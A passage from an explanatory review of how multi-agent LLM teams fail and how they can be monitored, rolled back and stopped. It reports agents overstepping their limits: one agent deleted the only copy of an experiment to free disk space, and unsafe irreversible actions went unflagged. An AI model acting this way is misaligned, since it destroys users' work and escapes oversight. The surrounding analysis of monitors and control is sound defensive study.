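The paper's main figure, that claim tracking prevents the final spread in at least 89% of runs, is an average for the weakest mode. In the LangGraph team, the fast mode prevented the spread in only 58% of runs when the claim appeared as company policy. The averages also include the plain claims, which teams usually rejected without help. Without those claims, the averages are 86%, 90% and 93% for the three modes and only 6% for self-reflection.

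Detecting false claims helped little when the program could not stop them. In a separate test with no defence, only 2.2% of final results were free of the false claim. When Xie and colleagues kept the program's checks but removed its ability to block or return messages, 3.1% of results were free of it, although this version used almost five times as many tokens as the test with no defence.

They also fitted their contagion model to some of these runs. In the LangGraph team, the fast mode lowered the transmission probability β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that ended up with the claim from 80% to 18%. The strict mode lowered them to 0.04 and 4%. According to the model, the claim would still spread at first, by about 12% a round in the fast mode and 7% in the strict mode, compared with 65% with neither. At 12% a round, the number of agents with the claim doubles in about six rounds,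 so a defence that works in a short task might not be enough in a long one.

Verification relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. A team working on an unfamiliar problem may have no such reference, which would leave many claims undecided. If the program confirmed a false claim early, it would also send back true claims that contradicted the false one.

### Where to put extra evidence

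Checking every message is expensive, so it would help to know which agent most needs better information. Yu and colleagues used REPA, their method for predicting how errors travel through a team, to choose one agent to receive retrieved documents. They compared four arrangements on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles:

- No agent receives the documents.
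- The agents at the start of the workflow receive them.
- Every agent receives them.
- Only the agent chosen by REPA receives them.

Across three Qwen models, the REPA arrangement raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. It was more accurate than giving the documents to the first agents and used fewer tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used 1.7 to 1.8 times as many tokens as REPA. Compared with REPA, this was clearly more accurate with the 14-billion-parameter model, slightly more accurate with the smallest model and slightly less accurate with the largest.

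These questions contained no planted errors, so the experiment tested where to put evidence, not whether evidence stops a false claim. The gain over no retrieval shows that documents help, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from REPA's choice of agent, because none of the four arrangements gave the documents to one agent chosen at random.

In a second experiment, which comes closer to repairing a fault, Yu and colleagues disabled selected agents in six workflows by telling them to return only a placeholder, then let each repair method restore one agent's original instructions. Accuracy was about 0.17 with the agents disabled, 0.31 after REPA chose which agent to restore, and 0.32 with no agents disabled. REPA did better than choosing at random, always restoring the last agent, or restoring the agent whose output had changed most. But REPA could compare the faulty run with a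 fault-free run of the same question, which a developer would rarely have, and an agent that returns a placeholder is easier to spot than one that returns a plausible mistake.

### Do checkers repeat the workers' mistakes?

Checkers may know no more than the agents they check, as with the reviewing agent in the purchasing team, and they often run on the same model. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, two independent wrong guesses would match only a third of the time.

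Suppose a system accepts an answer only when two models agree, and each model is wrong on 20% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, and they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the system accepts a wrong answer 2.4% of the time. If the second model instead fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, the figure rises to 6%. Self-reflection is the extreme case because the same model checks its own answer using the same information. This may explain why self-reflection stopped so few of the disguised claims in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

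One way to limit errors is to give the checker evidence other than another agent's report. If a research agent misreads a manufacturer's page, a reviewer that opens the page itself can catch the mistake, even if both agents run on the same model. Software tests have the same advantage because they run the program instead of relying on an agent's account of it. This approach seems the best supported, although a reviewer could misread a confusing page in the same way the research agent did.

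Designers can also use different models for different agents. Reid and colleagues recommend this, even though a mixture of models didn't prevent the mailing-list search in AI Village. They also suggest hiding agents' answers from one another until all have answered, or assigning one agent to argue against the majority. These steps reduce the pressure to agree, but they can't supply a fact that no agent on the team has.

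A developer can also train a model specifically to check agents' work. *Locating Hidden Failures* found that general-purpose models judged whole runs poorly. On software-repair tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of failed runs. The researchers then trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on runs in which people had marked the mistakes. Scout chose the most promising of several finished attempts at each task.

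| Task set | Single attempt | Attempt chosen by Scout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biological data analysis) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among the same attempts, the success rate was 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and 75.8% on SWE-bench. A small checker can therefore add something that a much larger model doesn't. But the method needs several complete attempts at every task (five on Terminal-Bench). That is acceptable in a test environment, but in the warehouse, five attempts could mean five real orders before Scout had chosen one.

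Human reviewers often know things that agents don't, as the staff of the Stockholm café did, but they get tired and start to approve requests out of habit. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many they catch. The same test would work for automated checkers and would directly show how much their blind spots overlap with those of the agents they check, at least for the kinds of error the designer thought to include.

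### Undoing what agents have done

When a check fails, the designer may want to return the system to an earlier state. An agent's memory is simple to restore, because the software can save a copy from time to time, called a checkpoint, and load it later. But loading a checkpoint does not undo the effects of actions outside the agent.

Suppose the purchasing agent saves a checkpoint at 9:00, orders 20 units at 9:05 and crashes at 9:10. An operator restores the checkpoint. The agent's memory has no record of the order and the stock figure still shows a shortage, so the agent orders another 20 units. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) calls this an unrecorded external effect and found no general mechanism that keeps agents' checkpoints consistent with arbitrary outside actions.

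Designers usually guard against duplicates by giving every request a fixed ID. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes how the receiving system keeps a lasting record of completed requests so that it can ignore repeats. Language models complicate this because an agent may change the request after a restart, for example by ordering 25 units instead of 20 or going to another supplier. The ID should therefore belong to the task rather than to the particular request, and the record should be stored where restoring the agent doesn't alter it.

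If the first order was itself a mistake, the system needs compensation, a second action that reverses the first, such as a cancellation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that designers define a reversing action in advance for each outside action. Designers would also mark whether agents can reverse each action fully, partly or not at all, and agents would need explicit permission for irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

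Compensation becomes harder when other agents have already reacted to the original action. Suppose the two ordering agents can see each other's orders. The first orders 20 units, so the second orders nothing. If an operator then cancels the first order, the cancellation works but leaves the warehouse 20 units short, so the operator also has to prompt the second agent to reconsider.

Some actions cannot be undone or compensated for. *Locating Hidden Failures* reports 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs. Three-quarters of these actions were irreversible, and agents took 97% of the 65 without acknowledging any risk. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the task as solved. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a list of forbidden commands would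 not have been enough to prevent them.

Rollback doesn't repair a bad plan. If the purchasing team rolls back to before its order, the plan still calls for a substitute, and the agents will probably order it again. Someone has to find the false claim and correct it before the agents continue.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends linking every external action to the records that justified it. If a record later proves wrong, the operator can then find the actions that depended on it. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey examined offered any way to roll back.

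Reid and colleagues also suggest a cancellation window, a period in which people can still withdraw an action. This makes mistakes easier to undo, but it adds delay to the loop. If the warehouse holds every order for a day and its stock figure is already a day old, the largest safe total correction falls from 100% to about 62%. Two agents that each correct 40% would then be unstable again, and each would have to correct less than 31%.

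### Stopping without making things worse

A person who notices that something is wrong needs the authority and the means to stop it. Reid and colleagues list pausing a workflow, withdrawing an agent's access to tools and switching to manual control as ways to do this. They warn that when an orchestrator is stopped, the agents it started can keep running unnoticed. Stopping an agent should therefore automatically stop every agent it started. Time limits and caps on the number of agents would contain any that the shutdown missed.

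Stopping can also do damage. If both ordering agents stop, customers gradually empty the shelves. Designers of safety-critical machines address this with runtime assurance, which monitors a running system and intervenes when necessary. Belter and Głąbowski trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour.

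In the warehouse, a monitor could switch off both agents once the stock is more than 120 units from its target. A simple rule would then correct 25% of the previous day's deviation each day. From a surplus of 100, the stock would fall to 20 below target and then to 140 below, when the rule would take over. On the following days the shortage would be 135, 100, 66 and 41 units, and the loading bay would never jam. The recovery is slow, so the threshold has to leave enough room for it. If the two agents resumed as soon as the shortage fell below 120, the swings would start again.

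This protection works only if the monitor's information is accurate. If the stock figure is wrong, the simple rule will use it just as the agents did.

When several loops run on one network, a fallback that is safe for one may upset another. Tall and colleagues showed that a loop may be stable only while a second one is running, so switching off the second would make the first unstable. Belter and Głąbowski note that existing Open RAN safeguards are mostly fixed rules, which suppress some actions or restore earlier settings after performance has dropped. Operators can use a simulated copy of the network to predict what an action would do, but they still need a rule for deciding whether to allow it. To fill this gap, Belter and Głąbowski propose a layer that would recheck the assumptions behind each decision.

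Teams of language-model agents rarely have a simple controller that could finish the job. The nearest equivalent is to hold all outgoing actions, keep the records and call a person. The hard part is deciding when to do this. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, a software-repair agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of this difference may come from harder tasks, but it suggests that stopping at the first mistake could prevent many others. The study proposes using a verifier such as Scout to stop agents at that point during a run, but its tests with Scout used only finished runs. On the two kinds of long run it examined, even the best general-purpose model found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the failed runs.
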